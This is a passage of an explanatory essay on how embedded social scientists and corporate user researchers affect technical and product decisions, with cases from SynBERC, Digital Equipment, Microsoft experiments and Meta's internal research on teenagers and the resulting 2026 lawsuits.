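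*Affective Labor in Integrative STS Research* (Branch and Duché, 2022) gives a clearer example. A philosopher asked a data scientist to explain each word of the sentence "I treat data to extract knowledge." At "I", he described how he worked and mentioned that he did not read papers by women. He traced this to a class of talkative female students he had once taught. The philosopher asked whether he had since met any women whose work convinced him, and he thought of a co-director of his own laboratory. The philosopher also pointed out that he might be missing results he needed for the best possible analysis. He decided to change his reading habits. We know what he did before and why he reconsidered, but we have only his word that he kept to the decision.

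### The quarrel at SynBERC

The anthropologist Paul Rabinow had a much more ambitious plan. In 2006 the NSF agreed to fund the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), a group of university laboratories led from Berkeley by the chemical engineer Jay Keasling. Its researchers wanted to build new functions into living cells from standard parts, much as electrical engineers build circuits. According to Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett, the NSF made the award conditional on an "ethics" component, and Keasling was willing to include one. Rabinow, a professor at Berkeley, took charge of it with Bennett.

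They called their part of the centre Human Practices because they did not want to be ethicists who gave advice without taking part in the work. Rabinow and Bennett argued in *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice* that biologists, anthropologists and ethicists faced the same problems and should work on them together, which "requires more than observation and advice". On its OpenWetWare page, *Rabinow lab*, the group said its main question was how to organise such varied people so that they would be more likely to achieve their near-term goals. This would have been little help to a biologist deciding which safety procedure to adopt.

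The two sides fell out over safety. The New York Times covered the dispute in October 2011, in an article that GMWatch reposted as *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011). Rabinow feared that somebody could order harmless-looking pieces of DNA from commercial suppliers and assemble them into a deadly virus. He said that in memoranda, published papers and conversations with Keasling he had proposed practical ways to improve security and prepare for accidents, and that the centre had largely ignored them. Keasling called the idea of a terrorist ordering DNA in this way "kind of far-fetched" and said synthetic biologists policed themselves carefully. The centre maintained that its DNA and proteins were no more dangerous than those biologists had used since the 1970s.

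The biologists also said that Rabinow had not done his job. Keasling said that Rabinow had neither explained what he wanted to do nor done it. Kevin Costa, the centre's administrative director, said that Rabinow never produced a practical handbook that scientists or companies could understand. Companies working with the centre had also asked how to communicate with the public after an accident, and Costa said they never received an answer. Rabinow replied that his work was not hard to understand and that planning for public communication was not his responsibility.

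In March 2010 the NSF sided with the biologists on this point. It reported that some of the centre's work on these dangers was mainly observation and not "proactive and developmental", and it called for new leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who was already SynBERC's strategic director, replaced Rabinow as head of the group. Rabinow stayed as a researcher until July 2011, when he resigned, saying that the scientists were indifferent to their responsibilities to society. Three of his doctoral students also resigned. One was Stavrianakis, so the sharpest critic of STIR had also been through the failure at SynBERC.

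The NSF's criticism is strong evidence that Rabinow's group had not delivered what its funder wanted, but it does not show that he was wrong about the danger or that the biologists would have acted on a better handbook. Costa's explanation was more even-handed than Keasling's. He thought the biologists had been waiting for Rabinow to take the lead, while Rabinow had been waiting for them to show more enthusiasm. The memoranda would help settle the matter by showing how specific Rabinow's proposals were.

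Rabinow and Bennett later wrote a book about the experience, and Viseu quotes their conclusion that they "should have known better" than to accept the arrangement. They had been the only people at SynBERC who depended entirely on its money. Rabinow received about $723,000 over five years, roughly 3 per cent of the centre's $23.3 million grant and close to the share the genome project first set aside for ELSI.

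SynBERC continued to work on the subject. EBRC (2019), its successor, describes a Policy & Practices group that worked on biosafety and biosecurity, environmental regulation, ownership and the training of leaders. These are familiar policy topics with obvious audiences, and they are much closer to what the NSF and the companies had asked for.

### Who invited them, and who paid?

| | Cornell | STIR | SynBERC |
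|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the placement | The NSF's call for bids required a plan for social and ethical issues | Fisher's project found laboratories willing to take part | The NSF made it a condition of the grant |
| Who paid | The facility | The NSF, through Arizona State University | The centre |
| Main question | How does this facility work? | Could this decision be otherwise? | How should biologists and social scientists work together? |
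| Length | About three years | Usually 12 weeks | About five years |
| Reported effect on technical decisions | None | Adjustments in about 20 of 30 studies | Rabinow said the centre largely ignored his proposals |

The shortest visits produced the most changes. STIR scholars asked about choices a researcher was already facing, and the researcher could act on the answer the same week. The visits cost the laboratory little, and its director did not have to defend the scholar's salary in a report to the NSF. Viseu and Rabinow questioned how their hosts ran the whole organisation. Only the people in charge could act on those questions, and they had taken on Viseu and Rabinow to satisfy a funder.

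Most STIR changes, such as wearing a lab coat again, were also much easier to make than the ones Viseu and Rabinow wanted, such as redesigning a centre's security. The social scientist's findings did not stop a project or delay a release in any of the three cases.

A fourth case, at the University of Virginia, went further. The psychologist Michael Gorman and the materials scientist James Groves jointly supervised a graduate student there. Before choosing a topic, the three charted global problems and looked for one that a master's project in nanotechnology could help with. They settled on heart disease. The student tested materials for a tiny platform that might one day hold a blood cell still, so that engineers could model how it changes shape as blood flows. The work led to a patent application. Gorman and colleagues report that Groves told Gorman the social aim had made the science better,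 because he would otherwise have given up on such a hard problem. The social aim changed what the project attempted, which is the highest level of the scale, but the account again comes from the social scientist, and the project was only a master's thesis.

Embedding seems to have changed what individual researchers did at the bench more than the ELSI grants did, though few of the grants had tried to change this. The grants had more influence on rules that applied to everyone, such as the guidance on family studies sent to every American review board. They also left scholars freer to criticise. Viseu notes that ELSI money paid for important critical histories of genetics, and doubts that nanotechnology's social scientists produced anything comparable.

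She therefore recommends a partial return to the older model. She wants a separate body, more independent than the ELSI programme was, to award the money, and other social scientists to judge the work. She says scholars who do go into laboratories should go in teams, and the host should not control their funding. This arrangement would have spared her the database, and it might have let Rabinow publish his warnings without losing his post, but it would not have made anyone at Cornell or Berkeley follow their advice. Gorman needed such protection less, because he co-supervised the student and helped choose the topic.

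## How do user researchers influence product decisions in companies?

User researchers in technology companies have none of the protection that Viseu wanted for social scientists in laboratories. The company pays them, decides what they work on and owns what they write. But they mostly study choices that their colleagues have to make soon anyway, an advantage that Viseu lacked at Cornell.

A user researcher studies a product's current and potential users to help the company decide what to build. She interviews and surveys them, visits them at home or at work, and watches them try out designs, which is known as usability testing. Some user researchers trained in psychology or anthropology and others in design or computing, so only some are social scientists.

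### From a request to a decision

Suppose a company sells train tickets through an app. The product manager, who decides what the team builds, notices that many customers choose a ticket and then leave without paying. She asks a researcher whether customers would like a simpler payment page. The researcher asks what decision depends on the answer, and learns that the manager has three weeks to decide whether the team should spend the summer rebuilding the page. Judd Antin, a former head of research at Airbnb, said on the podcast Awkward Silences that the first question a researcher receives is usually not the real one.

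Suppose a user researcher watches twelve customers buy tickets. Seven hesitate at a button marked "Confirm" because they think it will charge their card before they have chosen a seat. She shows clips to the manager, a designer and two engineers, and suggests a new label. The manager also has to consider an engineer who says the old payment code needs rebuilding anyway, a finance director who wants more revenue this quarter, and a senior executive who admires a rival's one-page checkout. The manager decides to try the new label first, and to cancel the rebuild if sales rise.

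The new label changes a detail of the product, while cancelling the rebuild changes a decision about it. The researcher helped bring about both changes but had no vote on either.

Something similar seems to have happened at Airbnb. Lenny Distilled's *Judd Antin*, a collection of quotations from a podcast interview, includes his claim that "we changed seven characters and made Airbnb millions of dollars". The company changed the wording on a button after research found that customers thought it was scary. Antin is our only source for the millions, but a company can measure the effect of a new label precisely, so the claim is plausible.

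Researchers usually have more requests than they can handle. Antin said most of the researchers he knew were working on 12 to 18 projects at once, and that he was exaggerating "only a little bit". Dave Hora, the first researcher at several companies, said on the same podcast that the best requests to accept came from people who already believed research could answer their question. This matches the survey of Canadian professors, in which users' receptiveness was the best predictor of whether anyone used the research.

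### One product team or a central group?

Some companies assign each researcher to one product team. Others keep researchers in a central group that runs studies for any team that asks.

Christiana Lackner, who leads research on construction software at Autodesk, prefers the first arrangement. She argued on Awkward Silences that complex products take a long time to understand, so a visiting researcher can do little more than hand over her findings and let the manager decide. A researcher who already knows the product can quickly choose a method, or tell the team it can safely launch without a study and check the results afterwards.

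The drawback of placing a researcher in a product team is that the team's goals limit what she studies. A researcher assigned to the payment page may study its buttons in detail but never get to ask whether the company should sell coach tickets. She may also find it awkward to criticise a product when her closest colleagues' bonuses depend on it. A central research group can compare findings from several products, and its members report to someone who is not responsible for the product they are studying. But the group often hears about decisions late, and a busy product team can choose not to consult it.

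### How often do developers follow the advice?

A central group at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, kept unusually good records of what happened to its advice. *Making A Difference* (Sawyer, Flanders and Wixon, 1996) describes ten inspections that the group carried out in 1994 and 1995. The inspectors worked in pairs and checked each product against written principles, without testing it with users. They gave the developers a list of problems with a suggested solution for each. The developers had to reply in writing, saying which problems they would fix, when, and how much work it would take.

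The inspectors found 664 problems, and the developers promised to fix 519 of them, or 78 per cent. The inspectors later checked new versions of six products. In five, the developers had fixed as many problems as they had promised. In the sixth, they had promised to fix 71 per cent but had so far fixed only 37 per cent, because they prioritized new features and software bugs.

This is good evidence that usability advice changes details, since most of these problems would probably have stayed in the products for longer without the inspections. But 78 per cent is probably higher than the usual rate. The group asked for written replies partly to discourage clients who were unlikely to act, and the inspectors reported the success themselves. A confusing label and a missing help system also each counted as one problem. Developers were no more likely to promise to fix severe problems than minor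 ones, so they may have chosen the easiest fixes.

The records also give some support to Lackner's argument. For two products, the inspectors had worked with the developers for a long time and earned their respect, and those developers promised to fix 92 and 91 per cent of the problems. But another team promised to fix 96 per cent, and Sawyer and colleagues mention no such relationship there.

Sometimes developers are right to ignore the advice. Molich, Jeffries and Dumas (2007), in *Making Usability Recommendations Useful and Usable*, examined reports by 17 professional teams that had evaluated the same hotel booking website. They picked six problems that most of the teams had noticed and rated 84 comments on them. Only 14 comments, or 17 per cent, recommended a fix that would solve the problem and was clear enough to carry out. One team found that nobody understood a room type called "Run_Of_House"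 and told the hotel to delete it. The term means the hotel assigns a room at check-in, and the hotel may well have needed the category. The ratings are the opinions of three usability experts, who could not consult the website's developers.

These studies cover short jobs that end with a list of problems. Sawyer and colleagues left out their group's long projects because they could not separate their own contribution from everyone else's. A researcher who spends years with a product team may have more influence than an inspector, but it is much harder to measure.

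### A number from millions or an explanation from twenty

An A/B test shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of six designs for a house-hunting tool on a Microsoft website. The best design raised revenue by almost 10 per cent, and the company did not need to know why. Kohavi's later book of the same title reports that a new layout for advertisements on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, raised revenue by 12 per cent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States.

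The tests also showed that experts were bad at predicting what would work. Only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. This embarrassed designers and managers, but it also weakened researchers' position, because their recommendations are predictions too. A manager who doubted a researcher's advice could now settle the argument by testing it.

If one customer in ten misunderstands a button, a researcher who interviews twenty customers chosen at random has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of interviewing at least one who does. If only one in a hundred misunderstands it, the chance is 18 per cent. Twenty interviews also cannot establish that a new button raises the share of visitors who buy something from 5 to 5.1 per cent. An A/B test with a million visitors in each group can, because that difference is about three times the standard error (the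 typical size of a chance difference), but it won't reveal what customers thought the old button meant.

The number can be right about what people did and still lead to the wrong decision. A bug in one Bing experiment gave users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Both were measures that Bing's executives wanted to increase. Kohavi and colleagues explained the problem by splitting the number of searches into three parts:

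searches per month = users × visits per user × searches per visit

If 1,000 users each visit a search engine ten times a month and search twice per visit, they make 20,000 searches. If bad results push searches per visit up to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. But if annoyed users later cut their visits from ten to eight, it falls to 17,600. A short experiment can end before visits drop and so record only the increase. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommended aiming to increase visits per user, on the theory that satisfied people come back.

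Anyone who had watched twenty people use the faulty version would have seen the problem within minutes. Microsoft instead solved it with a better metric, which its experimenters worked out without interviews by thinking about why people search.

According to Fox Business' *Netflix Users*, Netflix asked potential customers what they most wanted to know before signing up, and almost half wanted to see the full catalogue of films and programmes. When Netflix tested a page that showed titles, fewer people joined. The designer Navin Iyengar concluded that companies should observe what people do, not what they say. He was right about predicting sign-ups, but the result does not show that people were wrong about what they wanted. Some may have looked at the titles and sensibly decided not to pay, which the test would have counted as a failure.

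*Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation* (2021), a review of research on controlled experiments, found that companies combined these tests with interviews and observation, which they used to suggest ideas for experiments, get reactions to sketches before building a working version, and explain results. Researchers are therefore useful before and after a test, but companies usually decide what to launch based on the test results.

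### Antin's argument

In 2023 Antin published an essay called *The UX Research Reckoning Is Here*, which argued that researchers were losing their jobs partly because they had been doing the wrong kind of work. He has since developed the argument in interviews. He divides research into three kinds, which the ticket company can illustrate:

- Macro research informs strategy over the next 18 to 24 months, such as whether to start selling coach tickets.
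- Middle-range research aims at a general understanding of users, such as how families plan a holiday.
- Micro research improves a particular design, for instance by finding out why customers stop at the "Confirm" button.

*The UX Research Reckoning Is Here*, Rachitsky's notes on a January 2024 interview with Antin, summarises the complaint that most research is middle-range and, though interesting, has too little effect on the business. Managers would understandably ignore such research. At the ticket company, people have to decide about coaches and design the button, but nobody has to make a decision about how families plan holidays. Antin said on Awkward Silences that this kind of understanding was often "too vague" and should serve a specific business problem. He also thought researchers had spent 10 or 15 years reacting to requests and supplying information for other people's decisions.

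In UserTesting's *The UX Research Reckoning one year later* (2024), an interview with the head of a company that sells research software, Antin called for more macro and micro research. He thinks researchers tend to look down on micro work, although it is the easiest to defend. If a researcher finds out why customers abandon a page, and an A/B test shows that the fix brings in more customers, she can quantify her contribution.

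His harshest criticism is that companies often commission research for show. In Lenny's Podcast's *The UX Research reckoning is here* (2024), he called this "user-centered performance", work that people do to signal their devotion to customers, "not because we want to make a different decision". The National Research Council would call this symbolic use. Sawyer and colleagues worried about the same thing in 1996, and insisted on written reports partly because a team might otherwise ignore their advice and still claim that the usability group had approved the product. They wrote that the group's effect would then be negative, because the team would have less reason to improve anything.

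Antin has managed many researchers, but in these interviews he relies on experience and does not count how many studies of each kind changed a decision. A count might also mislead, because the effects of middle-range research, like those of the ethnographies Dourish defended, are slow and spread across many decisions. Managers could therefore underrate it even if it worked. The value of micro research is easier to prove, so insecure researchers have good reason to do more of it, but that does not mean it changes more decisions.

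### Are researchers or managers to blame?

Eniola Abioye, a researcher at Meta, disputed Antin's diagnosis in *Responding to the reckoning* (Abioye, 2024). She wrote that in almost ten years she had seen researchers do every kind of study, and that companies had judged their work by its effect on the business long before 2022. She argued that managers would have noticed at the quarterly reviews if researchers had been doing the wrong work. She blamed the layoffs on high interest rates and inflation, which led companies to protect the jobs that brought in revenue most directly. But she agreed with Antin that researchers needed more business sense and should stay involved after delivering their findings.

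Her point about reviews is weaker than it sounds, because a researcher could be praised at quarterly reviews for studies that changed nothing. UserTesting's *Navigating the Turbulence* reports that in a survey of nearly 500 researchers by User Interviews, the recruiting company behind Awkward Silences, 83 per cent said they judged their impact by praise from colleagues or similar signals.

Other critics objected that Antin was blaming researchers for problems that leaders like him had helped create, according to Recall's *The UX Research reckoning is here* (2024), an automated summary of the podcast. After all, middle-range studies usually need a manager's approval, and a junior researcher can't easily refuse to do research for show.

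Some of the evidence points to managers' time and incentives. Hora said that overworked product managers no longer had time to help their teams think about users and risks. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (Gorichanaz, 2024) studied the experiences of 14 American UX professionals, a group that includes designers as well as researchers. It identified five kinds of workplace where companies employed people to design around users' needs but failed to do so. The five, which include "Moving Fast and Breaking Things" and "Sidestepping Responsibility", differ in how fast the company works and how clear its vision is. Gorichanaz also cites earlier research which found that a company could hire more UX staff while other departments remained hostile to their work.

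Fourteen people are too few to show how common these workplaces are, and UX professionals have an interest in blaming somebody else. The records from Digital are better evidence because they include the developers' own reasons for not fixing problems. Some teams lacked the time or staff, some changes would have made the product perform worse, and sometimes the company cancelled the product. One product had lost its original developer, and his replacement did not know it well enough to make the changes. The inspectors did not cause these obstacles, and writing a better report would not have helped much.

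But the hotel study shows that experienced professionals often give poor advice, even on small problems that most of them can see. Both explanations therefore have some support, but they call for different remedies. Training researchers in business would improve their advice, but it would not give managers time to listen to it or a reason to delay a launch.

### Hiring and layoffs

User research grew quickly before the dispute. Gorichanaz cites estimates by the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen that the world had about 1,000 UX professionals in 1980, 100,000 in 2010 and a million in 2020. Researchers were a small minority of them. *The Best of Times for UX Research*, an essay from the late 2010s, put the number of researchers on LinkedIn at about 36,000. Abioye quotes figures from the job site Indeed showing that advertisements for UX researchers rose 566 per cent during the boom of 2020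 and 2021, and those for designers 265 per cent.

More than 500,000 technology workers were laid off between 2022 and 2024, according to UW News, the University of Washington's news service. Companies blamed high interest rates, falling revenue and too much hiring during the pandemic. Samuel So, a doctoral student who studied 29 of the workers, added that layoffs tended to raise share prices and that companies copied one another. By mid-2023, according to Abioye, there were fewer research jobs than at any time since the end of 2020.

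AI did not start the decline. Nearly half of the fall in US technology job advertisements from their peak to July 2025 happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025). These figures cover all technology jobs, and suggest that researchers would have lost work even if every study had been useful.

Antin's explanation would be more convincing if layoffs had affected researchers more than their colleagues. Abioye says they did in 2022 and 2023. In the User Interviews survey, 21 per cent of respondents reported layoffs of researchers in 2025, compared with 26 per cent for designers and 24 per cent for engineers, and UserTesting concludes that researchers were less affected. But these percentages measure how many respondents knew of any layoffs in each group, not how likely a researcher was to lose their job. If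 a company had 100 engineers, each with a 5 per cent chance of being laid off, and five researchers, each with a 10 per cent chance, and the chances were independent, it would almost certainly lay off at least one engineer but would have only a 41 per cent chance of laying off a researcher. Researchers who had left the profession were also less likely to answer the survey.

Technology companies continued to lay off workers in 2026, with about 196,000 affected by October (Gonzales, 2026, *Tech Layoffs 2026*). The industry has also become harder to enter. *Experience Requirements Have Tightened Amid the Tech Hiring Freeze* (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2025) found that the share of advertisements asking for at least five years' experience rose from 37 to 42 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Hora sees the same thing in user research. Beginners used to learn by arranging interviews and running simple usability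 tests, but product teams can now email their customers and do much of this themselves.

### AI that interviews users, or imitates them

AI tools can now interview customers and analyse their answers. In the User Interviews survey, 80 per cent of researchers used AI, 24 percentage points more than a year earlier, but 41 per cent viewed it negatively. Their most common worry was that it would make things up. *AI in UX*, a survey by the UX consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, found that AI saved time on nearly every task, but that unreliable output and managers' inflated expectations offset much of the gain.

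Antin said in June 2024 that a researcher with these tools could do the work of three or four people. He meant this as encouragement, but a company cutting costs could equally conclude that it needs a third as many researchers. He dismissed the idea of AIs interviewing other AIs as hype, but engineers have since built versions of it. *AgentA/B* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents act as customers and try two versions of a website, so a company can compare them before any real customer sees either.

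Simulated customers could probably find the confusing "Confirm" button, because the AI has learned from people's descriptions of similar problems on many websites. They are much less likely to discover a habit that nobody has written down, such as the nurses' use of a sheet of paper in the hospital example. An AI interviewer talking to real nurses might hear about it if a nurse thought to mention it.

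## What happens when researchers' findings conflict with a company's goals?

At the ticket company, clearer wording helped both customers and the business. Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, often had to recommend changes that would help users but lose the company money or attention. The public can now see what happened to much of their advice. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to journalists and the authorities, and lawsuits by states, school districts and families have made many more public. Leakers and plaintiffs' lawyers chose most of these documents, so they overrepresent conflict.

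### Teenagers and the "like" count

The Wall Street Journal published the first of Haugen's documents in September 2021. On one slide, researchers had written that 32 per cent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Meta, then still called Facebook, replied that the newspaper had left out favourable results. On 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who struggled with the problem more often said that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Both sides described the survey correctly, but it recorded what girls believed about Instagram's effect on them and could not establish how they would have felt without it.

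The Harvard working paper *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023) counts 19 internal studies of teenagers in the leaked documents, with 70 distinct recommendations. It follows one proposal, Project Daisy, from first tests to launch. Daisy hid the number of likes on a post from everyone except its author, so teenagers would worry less about how popular they looked.

In tests on Instagram, likes became less important to users, and some users reported benefits for themselves and others. People also found it harder to tell which posts were popular. Instagram's revenue fell by 1 per cent, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. If Instagram's annual revenue was about $20 billion, as Bloomberg reported for 2019, that would be a loss of about $200 million, with a range of $20 million to $380 million.

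The researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram, but called the decision "a judgment call". They advised against launching it on Facebook, where most users were older and cared less about likes. Instagram planned to launch it in March 2020. Staff then considered blocking the project because it had missed commercial targets, and it launched in May 2021 as a setting that users had to turn on to hide like counts. Instagram said hidden counts were "beneficial for some, and annoying to others".

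That explanation matches the test results, and the researchers' advice was lukewarm. But Instagram could have hidden the counts by default and let annoyed users bring them back. On the five-level scale, the research changed a detail of the product, and the commercial results probably helped prevent a larger change.

In 2019 Meta staff suggested disabling filters that imitate the effects of cosmetic surgery. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, supported the plan, as did the head of the Facebook app and outside advisers, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, turned it down. According to a complaint by the state of Massachusetts, Zuckerberg wrote that people clearly wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. Meta has said that it bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery. In August 2021 Zuckerberg also refused a request for more staff to work on addiction,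 self-harm and bullying, saying that staffing was "too constrained".

### Ranking by "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by how likely they were to start "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal reported that the formula gave one point for a like, five for a reaction such as a heart or an angry face, and 30 for a substantial comment. Suppose a user has a 50 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 5 per cent chance of writing a substantial comment on a political post. Counting only those responses, the photo scores 0.5 and the political post 1.5, so the political post appears first.

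Facebook's data scientists found that the company's ranking formula rewarded posts that made people argue. Misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and political parties in Europe told the company that they were publishing more attacks because attacks spread further. The researchers proposed removing the extra weight the formula gave to posts likely to be reshared through long chains of users.

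Facebook did this for political and health information in 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce interactions. The company replied to the Journal that people can exploit any ranking formula, and that political divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed.

Researchers had more success with the angry-face reaction. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts that attracted it were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had cut the reaction's weight in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less violence, and their activity did not fall.

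The Facebook case is good evidence that research changed the product, because we know the old weight, the finding and the new weight. But Facebook lost nothing by the change, so we can't tell from this case what it would have done if activity had fallen. Many of the researchers were data scientists with no training in social science.

### Did Meta stop or edit research?

The most serious allegations are that Meta's managers or lawyers stopped studies. In a 2020 project called Project Mercury, Meta and the survey company Nielsen studied what happens when people stop using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Lawyers for American school districts alleged in a court filing that Meta then cancelled further work and did not publish the result (*Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, Insurance Journal, 2025).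 Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

Meta's objection is reasonable, because people who give up Facebook for a study know they have done so and may expect to feel better. But a company that wanted to know whether giving up Facebook makes people feel better could have run a larger and longer study.

Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta for six years and studied safety in virtual reality, is one of six current and former researchers who gave sworn statements to Congress. In written answers to senators, Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, described how company lawyers intervened in research on sensitive subjects after Haugen's leak. He said they intervened at every stage:

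- They rejected some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data.
- They required changes so that other studies would collect less damaging information.
- They ruled out analyses that might make a product look harmful.
- They edited reports and decided who inside the company could read them.

Meta denies this. It told reporters that lawyers did not approve or reject projects and never edited results. It also said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replied that he and the other five had done many of those studies under the restrictions he described. They also disagree about an interview in which researchers heard about the sexual harassment of a child under 13. Meta says privacy law requires it to delete information collected from young children without verified parental consent. Sattizahn says the mother had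 consented and the researchers had recorded nothing that could identify the child.

Messages unsealed in October 2026 support part of his account. O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, quotes researchers who wanted to work with the University of Chicago to study young people's emotional lives over several years. One complained that the legal department was trying to "block or redesign" the study. Another asked, "If the study only included questions about social support/positive outcomes would legal approve?" O'Connor, a philosopher of science, is a critic of the industry and picked the most striking lines. Even so, the researcher probably would not have asked what the lawyers would approve unless they had some say over the study.

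The same documents contain a plan to get academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who argues that social media harms teenagers' mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. It is unclear how far the plan went. In *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, Heer (2026) quotes two of Haidt's academic critics, who both say Meta never approached them about him.

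### An edited presentation that led to a new product

The best evidence about the editing of findings comes from a trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026, because employees testified about it under oath. In July 2023, Instagram's designers and others prepared a presentation on teenage safety for the company's leaders. According to one slide, teenagers saw content unsuitable for recommending to them 1.5 times as often as adults did. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* reports that a company lawyer told the team to remove such figures to "limit" Instagram chief Adam Mosseri's "exposure to this information". Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns* (2026) reports that employees' messages about the changes mentioned "litigation risk" and avoiding "more facebook files", the name journalists had given to Haugen's documents.

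Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that nobody had ever told him to hide data from leaders before. Mosseri said that he had not known about the instruction and had never encouraged his staff to bring him less information. Fogu also helped Meta's case by testifying that he had been allowed to tell the leaders the figures aloud and that the presentation linked to the full reports. Under questioning by Meta's lawyer, he called the presentation the "catalyst" for teen accounts, which Instagram launched in 2024 with stricter settings and time limits on by default.

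If Fogu is right, this is the most important case of research changing a Meta product. Teen accounts changed the basic settings for millions of users, and managers chose defaults likely to reduce the time teenagers spent on the app. But Fogu still works for Meta, and dozens of states sued the company over teenagers' safety in October 2023, three months after the presentation. The lawsuits gave Meta a strong reason to act regardless of what its designers had found.

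The default setting also mattered for an earlier feature, "Take a Break", which reminds users to close the app. When Instagram launched it in 2021, Mosseri wrote that more than 90 per cent of the teenagers who turned it on in early tests had kept it on. He acknowledged in court that the share of teenagers who used it was in the low single digits. Fogu testified that Instagram knew fewer people would use the feature if they had to switch it on themselves. Mosseri explained the low use by saying that "most teens didn't want it", The Jerusalem Post reported. Instagram turned it on by default for teenagers in 2024.

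### What the courts decided

Four American cases produced five results in 2026, because a jury and then a judge ruled on different parts of New Mexico's lawsuit:

| Month | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | New Mexico, jury | $375 million penalty against Meta |
| March | Los Angeles, jury | Meta and Google negligent; $6 million to a woman who said she became addicted as a child |
| August | New Mexico, judge in the same case | Meta ordered to pay $567 million to address teenagers' mental health |
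| August | Oakland, state attorneys general | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion, with no admission of wrongdoing |
| October | A teenage plaintiff | Settlement during the trial |

Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July. That jury had to decide whether the companies designed their products negligently, not whether they suppressed research. The Oakland trial produced the most detailed evidence about research, but the settlement ended it in its second week. So no court has ruled on whether Meta's lawyers improperly changed studies, and Sattizahn's account remains an allegation that some documents support.

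The settlement nevertheless achieved some of what Meta's staff had proposed years earlier. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) lists terms that include hiding like counts for teenagers by default and banning filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. The first is close to Project Daisy and the second to the plan that Zuckerberg rejected. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that the investigation behind the case followed the newspaper reports on internal research, which began appearing in 2021. The research therefore seems to have helped change the product, but only after someone leaked it to people who could force the company to act.

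### The 2020 election studies

Meta had tried a different arrangement before the 2020 American election, when its researchers invited two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to help study how Facebook and Instagram affect politics. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics, and none of the 17 accepted pay from Meta. The academics and Meta's researchers designed the studies together and registered their hypotheses and methods before analysing the data. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that the company had no authority to restrict the findings, favourable or not.

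In one experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users to their normal feed or one that showed the newest posts first. The three-month experiment included more than 20,000 people on each platform. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Other experiments removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources, and also found little effect on attitudes.

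Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, observed Meta's project with outside academics as its independent rapporteur. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but did not consider the partnership a model for others. Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the academics depended on them to explain what data existed and what was possible. The academics were free to publish whatever they found, but they could only investigate what Meta let them see, and no rule required Meta to repeat the project.

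In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) challenged Guess and colleagues' experiment. Facebook had introduced emergency changes to its feed around the election to reduce misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that these changes cut the share of untrustworthy news that users saw by at least 24 per cent during the same months as the experiment. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with a version of the normal feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual.

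Suppose that the normal feed contains 10 untrustworthy posts in every thousand, the emergency version 7 and the chronological feed 8. An experiment during the emergency would compare 7 with 8 and find that the normal feed protects users from misinformation, while one a year later would compare 10 with 8 and find the opposite. Guess and colleagues defended their study, and had warned in their paper that the results might not apply to other periods. Meta had also announced some of the measures publicly. Bagchi and colleagues' criticism limits what anyone can conclude from the experiment about Facebook in ordinary times, but it does not make the experiment wrong.

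The partnership also answered a question much like the one behind Project Mercury. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid some people to stay off one of the platforms for the six weeks before the election and a comparison group to stay off for only the first week. The longer break improved people's reported emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. These effects are small, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. They are in the same direction as Mercury's, but they give no reason to think that the harm to a typical adult is large.

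Meta published this unwelcome finding about its products, with its employees among the co-authors, after abandoning a similar study the same year. The quality of the research may partly explain why Meta published one study and abandoned the other. But Meta had also promised outsiders in advance that they could publish, and breaking that promise would have been embarrassing.

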